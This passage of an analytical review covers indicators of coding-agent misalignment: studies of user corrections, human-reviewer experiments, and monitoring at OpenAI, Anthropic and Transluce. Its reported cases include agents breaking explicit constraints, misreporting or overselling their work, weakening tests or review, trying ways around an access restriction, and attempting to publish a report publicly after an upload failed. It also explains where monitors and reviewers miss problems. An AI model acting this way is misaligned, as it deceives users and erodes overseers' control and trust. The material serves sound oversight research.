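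In *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?*, Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues (2019) are more pessimistic. They reviewed the main theories of major accidents and found that most explain past accidents, but only a few suggest anything to measure. They also argue that if leading and lagging indicators describe earlier and later stages of the same accident, the two should be logically connected, and that nobody has demonstrated such a connection. They conclude that most published indicators are not "solid" enough.

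Swuste and colleagues are right that there is little empirical research and that many companies collect numbers whose relation to accidents is doubtful. But they go too far in saying that research has produced no conclusive evidence linking safety culture to safety without discussing the surveys by Payne and Kongsvik or the tests on mines, which found weak connections. Poor housekeeping, Payne's best predictor, is on a list of 11 basic risk factors that Swuste and colleagues themselves consider a possible starting point for indicators.

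The lack of evidence can also affect regulation. In 2026 EPA proposed to relax parts of its chemical accident rule, including requirements that lack specific data showing they reduce releases. CSB (2026) objected that the changes would be "a significant step backwards". By the formula above, about a year of records before and after the change would be enough to detect a halving of serious accidents across all of the roughly 15,000 facilities in Elliott and colleagues' data. But a national rule leaves no similar facilities outside it for comparison, and a requirement that applies to only a few hundred facilities would again leave too few accidents to detect such an effect.

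## Logs of real coding sessions: what user corrections show, and when

Refineries have too few serious accidents for most statistical tests. Coding agents go wrong often enough to fill a large dataset in months, but researchers mostly learn about these failures from users' complaints. Tang and colleagues studied these complaints in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects.

### How the study finds misalignment

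Most of the sessions (14,789) come from developers who exported their chats with a tool called SpecStory and published the files with their code. The other 5,785 come from the first release of SWE-chat. In about 12,200 sessions, the agent worked inside a code editor, where developers tend to supervise closely. In the rest, it ran from the command line, where they tend to hand over larger tasks.

The analysis has three steps, all of which use the language model GPT-5.4:

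1. The model reads a whole session, because a complaint in turn 8 may only make sense next to an instruction in turn 3. It writes a record of each misalignment, with quotations and turn numbers, and is told to ignore anything the developer did not object to.
2. The model then checks whether the quotations support each record. It kept 16,118 of 29,896.
3. It labels each remaining episode by form, cause, cost and resolution.

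The second step removed almost half of the records. In many of these, the model had assumed something the log did not show, for example that the agent never did a task, when the agent could have done it outside the chat. About 39% of the rejected records, or some 5,300, were removed because the developer had not objected, though some of those may describe real misbehavior that nobody noticed.

Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. They also looked for missed episodes in 30 sessions and rated the method's completeness 1.77 out of 2 on average. The model's labels were less reliable, matching the experts' agreed answer 84% of the time on the form of the misalignment, 72% on its cause and 64% on the severity of the damage.

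### What developers complained about

Tang and colleagues sorted the episodes into seven forms, which they call symptoms. An episode can have more than one, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | All episodes | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
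| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran malformed commands | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Many of these episodes were minor. One developer, for example, asked for pagination, and the agent built infinite scrolling instead. In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust. Another 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse.

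The count of eleven episodes with hard-to-reverse damage depends on severity, the least reliable label. When the researchers reran 500 sessions with a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, they reported only that such damage stayed below 2% of episodes, which would be about 320 episodes across the whole dataset. Such damage is clearly rare, but the count of eleven is too uncertain to support a trend.

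One of the eleven shows how the timing of corrections can vary within a single session. A developer wanted passwordless login, and the agent changed the cloud configuration in a way that replaced the store of user accounts. The developer complained after the existing user data was gone. The agent then proposed changes that would have deleted the store again, but this time the correction came early enough because an error message from the deployment tool revealed the deletion in advance.

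The outcome was visible in only 9.3% of episodes. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. Tang and colleagues conclude that safety currently depends on developers' oversight. That may be true, but the 91.5% figure is weak evidence for it, because the study excludes bad edits that an agent repairs before anyone complains.

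Malformed commands are a partial exception, since agents corrected about a fifth of these themselves. This is presumably a fifth of those with a visible ending, because only about 45 episodes of any kind ended in self-correction. A failed command usually returns an error at once, so the agent does not need a person to point it out.

### Fewer complaints, but more of them about broken constraints

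From February 2025 to April 2026, the rate of misalignments fell by roughly 0.8 per 100 user turns each month. Broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports became a larger share of the remaining episodes, while faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach became a smaller one.

Agents probably did improve, but the fall in the overall rate may exaggerate how much. Command-line sessions became more common over the period, and they had 5.1 misalignments per 100 turns, compared with 13.2 in editor sessions. If a sample went from all editor sessions to half of each, its rate would drop from 13.2 to about 9.2 even if no agent improved. Tang and colleagues recalculated the trends in symptoms separately for each setting, but they report the overall decline only for the two combined.

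The share of broken constraints rose significantly within each setting. The share of inaccurate self-reports also rose in both, but neither increase was statistically significant. Inaccurate self-reports are a more common complaint on the command line, so part of their overall rise may come from the changing mix of settings.

Broken constraints can also make up a larger share of misalignments without becoming more frequent. Suppose misalignments fall from 10 to 6 per 100 turns while the share that are broken constraints rises from 30% to 45%. Broken constraints then fall slightly, from 3 to 2.7 per 100 turns, while all other misalignments fall from 7 to 3.3.

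Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards code that passes tests because tests are easy to score, while it is harder to measure whether an agent follows a developer's rules and reports honestly. This explanation fits the pattern, but developers may also be giving agents more rules, which would create more opportunities for violations.

Either way, a company that tracked only its total correction rate would have seen steady improvement and missed the change in what was going wrong. It should at least count broken constraints and false reports separately. A count of failed tests would probably not replace those counts, because sessions with broken constraints had faulty code less often than expected by chance.

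### Does one bad session predict the next?

The study's only result about a precursor links consecutive sessions in the same project. The next session was misaligned after 51.9% of misaligned sessions and 33.6% of clean ones. To evaluate this as an alarm, we can treat a misaligned session as the warning and misalignment in the next session as the harm. We also need a base rate, which we can calculate by assuming that the share of misaligned sessions stays constant over time.

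1. Call that share *m*. Misaligned sessions follow either misaligned or clean ones, so *m* = 0.519*m* + 0.336(1 − *m*).
2. Solving this gives *m* = 0.336 ÷ 0.817, or about 41%.
3. Of 1,000 pairs of neighboring sessions, 411 therefore start with a misaligned session and raise the alarm. Harm follows in 51.9% of them, which makes 213 hits and 198 false alarms.
4. The other 589 pairs start with a clean session. Harm follows in 33.6% of them, which makes 198 misses and 391 quiet passes.

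| | Next session misaligned | Next session clean |
|---|---|---|
| Current session misaligned (alarm) | 213 | 198 |
| Current session clean (no alarm) | 198 | 391 |

Sensitivity is 213 ÷ 411, or 52%, and the false alarm rate is 198 ÷ 589, or 34%. When the alarm goes off, the odds of misalignment are about 1.5 times what they were before.

This is a weak warning sign. Using it to forecast every next session, we would be right 604 times out of 1,000, compared with 589 if we always predicted a clean session. The steady state is only an approximation because the misalignment rate was falling.

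It is not clear that a bad session does anything to the next one. An agent might leave behind broken code or a bad plan that causes more trouble, which would be real persistence. But suppose half of all projects have misalignment in 62% of their sessions and the other half in 20%, and that sessions within a project are independent of each other. Take 100 sessions from each half:

- 82 sessions are misaligned, 62 of them in the difficult projects. The expected number followed by another misaligned session is 62 × 0.62 + 20 × 0.20, or about 42, which is 52% of the 82.
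- 118 sessions are clean, 38 of them in the difficult projects. The expected number followed by a misaligned session is 38 × 0.62 + 80 × 0.20, or about 40, which is 34% of the 118.

These figures match the study's without any persistence. Any set of fixed project rates with the same average and a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points gives the same result, so the projects don't have to come in two types.

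Differences that large are plausible. The median editor session has three user messages, but 5% of command-line sessions have 59 or more, and a long session has many more chances to go wrong. Some developers also complain more readily than others, so the same agent would look more misaligned in their projects.

Malformed commands were the most persistent symptom. Among pairs of misaligned sessions, the second was 4.1 times as likely as usual to have them if the first did. In one case, an agent joined its commands with a symbol that the developer's version of PowerShell, a Windows command-line program, does not accept. An agent that does not know about this restriction may repeat the error every day until someone writes the restriction down.

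Comparing sessions that are further apart is a simple way to separate the two explanations. If trouble carries over, a bad session should predict trouble in the next session better than in the tenth session after it, whereas if projects just differ, it should predict both about equally well. Tang and colleagues have published their labels and session data, so other researchers could run this test.

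The explanation is less important for choosing which projects to watch, and the average over the last ten sessions would probably work better for that than the last session alone. But to prevent the next failure, a team needs to know whether to clean up after a bad session or change how the project is set up.

### How much the correction rate depends on the counting

In the September 2026 release of SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted in 4.5%. Tang and colleagues cite 41% and 5% from the April release. Pushback therefore seems to have become more common, which suggests that agents got worse, but the share of agent-written code that survived into commits also rose, which suggests that they got better.

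A change in the dataset's mix of projects and agents could explain both. The number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and more of the sessions came from agents other than Claude Code. Baumann and colleagues describe pushback and interruptions as relatively stable from January to September, which also supports this explanation.

Readers of the September paper could easily mistake an April figure for a current one. The paper reports that 59% of agent code survives, but a later passage still gives the share as less than half, which fits only the April data. A section limited to Claude Code reports that users push back after 39% of turns. That figure could reflect a real difference between agents, or it could also be left over from April.

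The definition has a larger effect than the release. Command-line sessions in Tang's study had 5.1 misalignments per 100 turns, and more than two-thirds of those sessions came from SWE-chat, where users pushed back in 41 of every 100 turns. This eightfold gap is unlikely to come only from users complaining several times about the same misalignment. SWE-chat counts it as a correction when users change their minds, as in "on second thought, skip the tests". Tang's second step would have removed many such cases.

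The labels add more uncertainty. Baumann and colleagues used a small, cheap model to decide whether each message was pushback, because each decision required reading the whole session up to that point. The model correctly classified 79 of 100 human-labeled messages. If all its errors were false positives, the true pushback rate would be about 25%, and if all were misses, about 67%. The real figure is probably much closer to 46%, but a five-point change between releases is small compared with this uncertainty.

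Pushback also depends on the type of task. It reached 74% in the cluster of requests about user interfaces, where people often want to adjust what they see. If a company moved its agents from server code to interface design, its correction rate could jump even if the agents behaved the same way.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. By default, the user must approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

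Anthropic thinks experienced users still supervise their agents, but in a different way. This is plausible, but the change also delays corrections. Someone who approves each command can refuse a bad one before it runs, while someone who has turned on automatic approval can only interrupt an agent that is already working. So the higher interruption rate may include corrections that users would once have made at the approval prompt. The study does not show which method stops more harmful actions. Experiments on reviewers can test that more directly.

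The experienced group is also unusual. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. People who tried the product and gave up never reached that group. Part of the difference may therefore come from who keeps using the product, and experienced users may also attempt harder tasks.

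Most interruptions were not clearly about misbehavior. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 of them, and the most common, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help.

A correction rate also partly measures the user's skill. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), a companion analysis to *Invisible Failures*, found that the least fluent users gave no visible sign of a problem in 85.6% of failed conversations, compared with 22.1% for the most fluent users. The most fluent users had more failures overall, probably in part because they try harder tasks.

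Beginners may abandon a session instead of correcting the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A session counted as abandoned if it failed without producing any code. If a company gives an agent to inexperienced staff, the rate of user corrections could therefore fall while more sessions fail.

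Anthropic uses corrections more convincingly in data on its own staff. From August to December, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A falling correction rate is more informative when another measure of the work also improves, but Claude judged the success here, so this is not independent evidence.

### The agent's own questions

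An agent can also stop to ask for clarification, which is a better candidate for a leading indicator because the question comes before the agent acts on a guess. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks it also asked more often than people interrupted it.

Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted the agent more often than it asked them questions, the reverse of Anthropic's finding. In their Claude Code sessions, the agent asked in 1.1% to 2.6% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, and users interrupted in 3.3% to 6.0%. The difference from Anthropic's figures surprised them. One possible reason is that SWE-chat counts only questions asked through the agent's special question tool, so it would miss a question in an ordinary message.

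Neither study tested whether questions predict misbehavior. More questions could mean that the task is difficult and likely to go wrong, or that the agent is resolving its doubts before they cause trouble. Many questions also have little to do with doubt. In Anthropic's data, 35% of the agent's stops offered a choice between approaches and 12% asked for missing passwords or access.

An agent's failure to ask a question may be more informative. In 44% of the episodes where an agent misread the developer, Tang and colleagues traced the problem to a gap in the request. One agent, asked for pagination, built endless scrolling when it could have asked what the developer meant. A monitor could therefore flag cases where an agent starts work on a vague request without asking anything. To find the false alarm rate, someone would have to count how often agents guess correctly in such cases, since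 users have no reason to mention a correct guess.

It isn't enough for an agent to ask questions if nobody checks the answers. In one session, an agent asked sixteen questions and got an empty reply to each. An indicator that counted its questions would have made it look unusually careful.

### What the logs leave out

Users reject a lot of agent work without necessarily saying so. In the SWE-chat sessions where Baumann and colleagues could match the agent's code to the final commits, users deleted 29.8% of the agent's lines. The researchers checked 100 of these deletions by hand, and in 92 the code did not return in any form. Developers may also delete good code because they drop an experiment or choose another design. But software can measure deletions even when nobody complains, so a sudden rise would be worth investigating even if the correction rate stayed flat.

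Harm that users do not notice is harder to find. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the code before and after each commit. Where agents wrote more than 99% of the code, commits introduced 0.76 potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.08 where people wrote all of it. The paper's introduction gives a smaller ratio than these figures imply, about 3.8 to 1. The agent-written commits also fixed more vulnerabilities, 0.52 per 1,000 lines compared with 0.04, but they added more than they removed.

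Users pushed back at similar rates regardless of how much of the code the agent wrote. If the scanner is roughly right, there was a large difference in security that the correction rate did not show. Scanners can raise false alarms, and a third of the findings came from a single rule about how projects refer to outside automation scripts. Even so, a scan before each commit could reveal a vulnerability long before an attacker or a user finds it.

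For some failures, the log records the user's complaint but not enough information to identify the cause. Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause in 27% of episodes, and in nearly half of those involving inaccurate self-reports or faulty code. Researchers looking for precursors of false reports will often need the state of the project and the full output of the agent's tools. Transluce's automated grading of SWE-chat doesn't depend on user complaints, but it too can only use what was recorded.

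Newer models still fail silently, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of their old ChatGPT requests to four newer models and found far fewer failures, but the vast majority were still silent. However, they used only single-message conversations, where the user has no chance to complain.

Some agents run with no user present to correct them. Anthropic excluded these non-interactive runs from its study of 400,000 sessions, but says they are a substantial share of activity. An agent running this way could break the same constraints as one in an interactive session and still have a correction rate of zero.

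## Experiments on human reviewers: why corrections can fall while misbehavior does not

Even when a user is present, inattention can keep the correction rate low. Session logs can't measure this inattention, but experimenters who plant bad actions can count the ones users miss. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026.

### One dangerous command per tester

The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the text of the prompt was fake, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

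Testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

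| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Adding a human reviewer after the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Six cases is a small sample, but it suggests that a person is a poor backup for the classifier, because both tend to miss the same commands.

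There are several reasons not to take 13.6% as the rate for ordinary developers:

- **Low stakes.** The testers worked on test projects and had little to lose. Someone whose own database is at risk would probably look harder.
- **Who reached 50 prompts.** Testers who click quickly may get through more prompts, so part of the decline could come from differences between people instead of fatigue.
- **No false alarm rate.** A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In an earlier test, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped.
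- **Commercial interest.** Anthropic published the results a week before it began making auto mode the default, and used them to justify the change.

These problems probably don't explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice makes sense only if people review such changes much more carefully than the testers reviewed their prompts, and the experiment did not test whether they do.

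### Approvals in real use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic thinks many users approve prompts by reflex. That is likely, but most prompts concern harmless commands, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Rejecting a plan may just mean the user prefers another approach.

The earlier Anthropic account put approvals at 93%. If the company counted the same way both times, refusals fell from 7% to 3%. Better agents or less attentive users could have caused the drop.

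Some people review an agent's code carefully but not its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or concerns did this more often than others, so awareness of the risk doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

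A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, so users in those sessions see no prompts to refuse.

Anthropic also compared actual harm by having a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

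This measure is closer to the outcome that matters than a count of refusals, but users chose their own mode and may have used each mode for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If a blocked action can itself trigger a flag, the auto mode group would contain more sessions where nothing bad happened, and its percentage would look too good.

### Independent experiments

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people catch more misbehavior when they are shown more information. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send the file to that auditor. An ordinary approval prompt shows nothing wrong, because the recipient and the tool are both permitted.

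Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. With a full log of the agent's earlier steps they approved 32.5%, and with a statement of the combined consequence they approved 24.2%. The drop from 32.5% to 24.2% could be due to chance.

People who saw the consequences also refused more of the harmless requests, 14% compared with 8% for people who saw the ordinary prompt. Overall, they refused 45% of requests compared with 27%, though both groups faced the same mix of good and bad requests. A company that switched to the better display and watched only its refusal rate would have concluded that its agent had become much worse.

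Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people from outside the software industry as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve or reject every action approved 40.3% of these overreaching actions. The seven included a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved and many users might welcome. Without that call, the approval rate is 32%.

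For another group, a model automatically approved eight routine actions, and people reviewed only the other ten, which included all seven that went too far. They approved 46% of those seven. Fewer, better-targeted prompts therefore did not make people stricter, although even the full 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

Reviewers also often don't know when they have missed something. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers an agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that passed the visible checks. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5, so a company could not rely on reviewers' confidence to find its weak reviews.

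A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a hidden defect came right after a task where the checks had failed, participants caught it 12 times out of 24. When one correct task came in between, they caught it only once out of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, though, and the overall detection rate was about the same before and after a visible failure. If the effect is real, an agent that usually works well could make its reviewers less careful within minutes.

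Better displays don't always make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new interface on 12 people. The participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with compromised agents, and only 8.6% noticed.

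The catch rates vary widely between experiments:

| Experiment | How common bad work was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One planted command per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Four of six tasks, two with hidden defects | 39% of hidden defects |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | Half of requests | 45% |
| Yan, every action reviewed | Seven of 18 actions | 60% |

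People caught the smallest share of bad actions where those actions were rarest. The tasks differ too much to prove that rarity was the cause, but it is plausible, because someone who has just refused one request has a reason to examine the next. Bad actions are presumably much rarer in ordinary use than in the last three experiments, so people probably catch a smaller share of them in practice.

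### Splitting the correction rate

The correction rate combines three quantities:

observed correction rate = misbehavior rate × chance that someone notices and corrects it + rate of corrections for other reasons

Suppose an agent's misbehavior doubles from 2% to 4% of actions. Over the same period its users grow tired, and their chance of catching misbehavior falls from 17% to 5%, as in Anthropic's experiment. Suppose the users also refuse another 2.66% of actions for other reasons, so that at the start they refuse 3% of all actions, similar to the refusal rate in real use.

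| Share of all actions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior | 2.00% | 4.00% |
| Misbehavior that users catch | 0.34% | 0.20% |
| Misbehavior that users miss | 1.66% | 3.80% |
| Corrections for other reasons | 2.66% | 2.66% |
| Observed correction rate | 3.00% | 2.86% |

Uncaught misbehavior more than doubles, while the correction rate falls slightly. The chance that users catch misbehavior falls by a factor of 3.4, so misbehavior would have to increase by more than that factor before they caught more instances than at the start.

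The other corrections make up almost nine-tenths of the total here, so a small change in how often users change their minds could outweigh a change in caught misbehavior. Correction rates in public logs have the same weakness because they include a lot of ordinary steering.

Reviewers may have good reasons to check less. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who keeps checking an AI's draft only while checking is worth the time. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to clean up if it gets through. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts contain an error.

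Above that threshold, a reviewer who knows the AI's true error rate checks just enough that errors get through in only 0.85% of drafts, whatever that rate is. If the rate falls from 10% to 2%, the reviewer catches errors in 1.15% of drafts instead of 9.15%, but the person who receives the work still gets errors in 0.85% of drafts.

This result depends on the model's assumptions, including how often people find errors. It gets worse if reviewers trust the AI too much. In a small experiment with an AI reviewer, Lijo told the reviewer that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate. The reviewer then let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. People may respond differently.

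### When fewer corrections do mean a better agent

A falling correction rate is good news if the reviewer stays equally attentive. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, come close to holding attention constant by replacing the human user with a simulated one. They rebuilt 109 tasks from real coding sessions and ran seven models on each task twice. After every agent turn, a language model playing the original user could send a message or stay silent.

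Each explicit correction counted as 1 and each hint of doubt as 0.2. Claude Opus 4.8, which solved the most tasks (63%), needed the fewest corrections, at 1.38 per run. MiniMax-2.7 solved the fewest (40%) and needed the most, at 2.17. Across the seven models, the correlation between corrections and the share of tasks solved was −0.92.

The simulated user doesn't get tired or come to trust an agent after a run of good work, so differences in the number of corrections mostly reflect differences between the agents. However, this measure is too coarse to rank similar models. For example, GLM-5.2 needed slightly fewer corrections than GPT-5.5 but solved fewer tasks. The number of corrections also measures how well agents complete coding tasks, which may have little to do with rare destructive actions.

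The simulated user also sometimes fails to step in. Kim and colleagues tested it on 89 recorded sessions, and in 96.1% of replays it let the agent continue at least once where the real user had intervened. This often happened when the new agent left the recorded path and none of the original user's messages fit. An agent that works in an unusual way could therefore get fewer corrections without being better.

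### Planted cases and random audits

To interpret a change in the correction rate for real users, a company has to measure either their attention or the misbehavior itself.

Planted cases can measure how closely reviewers are paying attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends mixing known bad outputs or replays of near misses into the items reviewers are asked to approve, and counting how many they catch. Anthropic's experiment was a test of this kind, and a company could run the same test on its own staff.

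In the example above, planted cases would show that the catch rate had fallen from 17% to 5%. The company would also have to read the refused actions and separate real misbehavior from changes of mind. It could then divide the caught misbehavior by the catch rate:

- Before: 0.34% ÷ 17% = 2%
- After: 0.20% ÷ 5% = 4%

*Catching One in Five* (2026) discusses the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a version of this correction that also allows for false alarms. There, the correction was for an AI judge rather than a person. The estimator, like any other formula, fails when the judge catches nothing. One judge reported no defects where human reviewers had confirmed 23.

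The planted cases have to resemble real misbehavior. If they are more obvious, reviewers will catch more of them and the company will underestimate how much gets through. They should also be rare, because reviewers who expect a test every day may become more careful than usual. The company should also repeat the test. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI erodes the skills that oversight requires, so a catch rate from the first month may not hold a year later.

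A random audit measures misbehavior directly. Experts examine a random sample of actions, including those that users approved, with enough time and information to judge them. By the sample-size formula used earlier for plants, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% requires about 1,200 audited actions in each period. If the misbehavior is a hundred times rarer, the audit requires about 120,000, which is too many to check by hand. Planted cases work better for rare misbehavior because a company can plant a rare kind of command as often as it needs to. However, they show only whether reviewers would catch the command, not how often agents attempt it.

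Auditors miss things too. The programmers who overlooked hidden defects could read the code and run their own tests. An audit therefore needs a few planted cases of its own.

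## Field records of deployed agents: small violations, blocked actions and incidents

Random audits are expensive, but companies that run agents already keep logs. Software can search these logs without waiting for a user to object. The results range from counts of small violations to detailed accounts of serious incidents.

### Small violations in real sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counts two behaviors, overselling success and monitor evasion. An agent oversells success when it makes its work look more complete or better checked than the log supports. It evades monitoring when it weakens tests, review or other oversight without the user's permission.

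In one case of overselling, a user asked an agent to convert a set of tests. The agent failed to convert one and deleted it. It mentioned the deletion in its written reasoning, but in its summary to the user it wrote "Integration Tests Converted" beside a check mark. The log contained all the evidence, whether or not the user ever found out.

Transluce had a language model grade each session against a rubric with a definition, a decision procedure and worked examples. Claude Fable drafted the rubrics from plain descriptions and annotated sessions, and staff reviewed and rewrote them. The grader recorded whether the behavior was present, whether that was hard to judge, and whether the case was severe. A case was severe if it was flagrant (blatant and persistent, or with signs of malicious intent) or consequential (for example, if it caused damage that is hard to reverse or put unreviewed code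 into production).

| Severe cases | Public sessions (SWE-chat) | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

That is about 86 and 95 public sessions, compared with a handful at Transluce, so chance does not explain the gap. But the two groups had different users and projects, and Transluce's staff build tools for watching agents, so they may supervise their own agents more closely. The definition of "severe" also depends on the project. An agent can push unreviewed code to production only if its permissions allow it, so a team could lower its rate by protecting its main branch without changing the agent's conduct. A team that wants to track conduct should probably count the flagrant cases separately.

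Transluce warns against comparing models, because each one worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. Suppose every model has severe cases in 4% of long tasks and 1% of short ones. A model with 80% long tasks would have an overall rate of 3.4%, while a model with 20% long tasks would have a rate of 1.6%. The first rate is about twice the second, even though both models behave identically on tasks of the same length.

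The rate could be a practical indicator within one company that has a steady mix of work. By the sample-size formula used earlier for plants, detecting a doubling takes about 1,240 sessions in each period if the starting rate is 1.9%, and about 23,500 if it is 0.1%. Nobody has checked whether teams with more of these violations later have worse ones. Bellamy's finding about workplace accidents suggests looking within one type of hazard, for example at whether agents that weaken code review in small ways later put damaging code into production.

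### Alerts inside OpenAI

OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes the system as it stood in March. The model GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed each session, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, within 30 minutes of its end. It gave suspicious sessions a category and a severity level.

Over five months, OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

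If there were 20 million runs, there was one moderate alert for every 20,000 runs. Transluce's rate of severe monitor evasion in public sessions is almost 400 times higher. A difference this large probably comes mostly from where each organization set its threshold, though OpenAI's agents may also have behaved better. A company therefore can't use another company's alert rate as a benchmark.

The monitor did not cover less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly in custom or local setups. But 0.1% of 20 million runs is still 20,000, twenty times the number of moderate alerts.

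OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case that employees reported on their own, as well as others that might have gone unnoticed. The additional cases are good evidence that employees don't report everything, but flagging every reported case is weaker evidence that the monitor misses little. If employees had reported 20 cases, a monitor that misses 14% of such cases would still have had a 5% chance of catching them all. Employees also tend to report what is easy to see, and a monitor can probably catch those cases easily too. Anthropic's testers and its classifier likewise tended to miss the same commands. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in ordinary traffic.

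One alert led OpenAI to change its instructions to an agent. The agent had received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction before settling on a permitted approach. OpenAI found that the wording of the instructions had encouraged this. After the change, similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. Mearns had asked whether anyone can see results improve after a manager acts on a leading indicator. This is a small example, although the warning and the evidence of improvement both came from the same monitor.

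OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers the system had by late October: activation probes, which read a model's internal state, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported gaps in the coverage of the system OpenAI used in July.

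All this makes alert counts hard to compare over time. The March monitor covered coding by staff, and the later system also covers training and testing, where agents face stranger tasks and more broken ones. A rise in alerts could come from the wider coverage alone, just as near-miss reports rise when a plant starts asking for them.

Alerts also need review before they count as confirmed cases. OpenAI offers outside developers a service that can stop an agent's conversation when it detects a possible problem, such as one involving sensitive data. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that a flag means somebody should review the agent's actions, and that the service can miss problems or flag legitimate work. A company that uses such a service as an indicator should count the flags that reviewers confirm and record how many they dismiss.

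### Blocked actions

When a safety check stops an agent's action, the event resembles a demand on a plant's safety system, which API puts in Tier 3. Anthropic describes three cases in which auto mode's classifier stopped its own staff's agents:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
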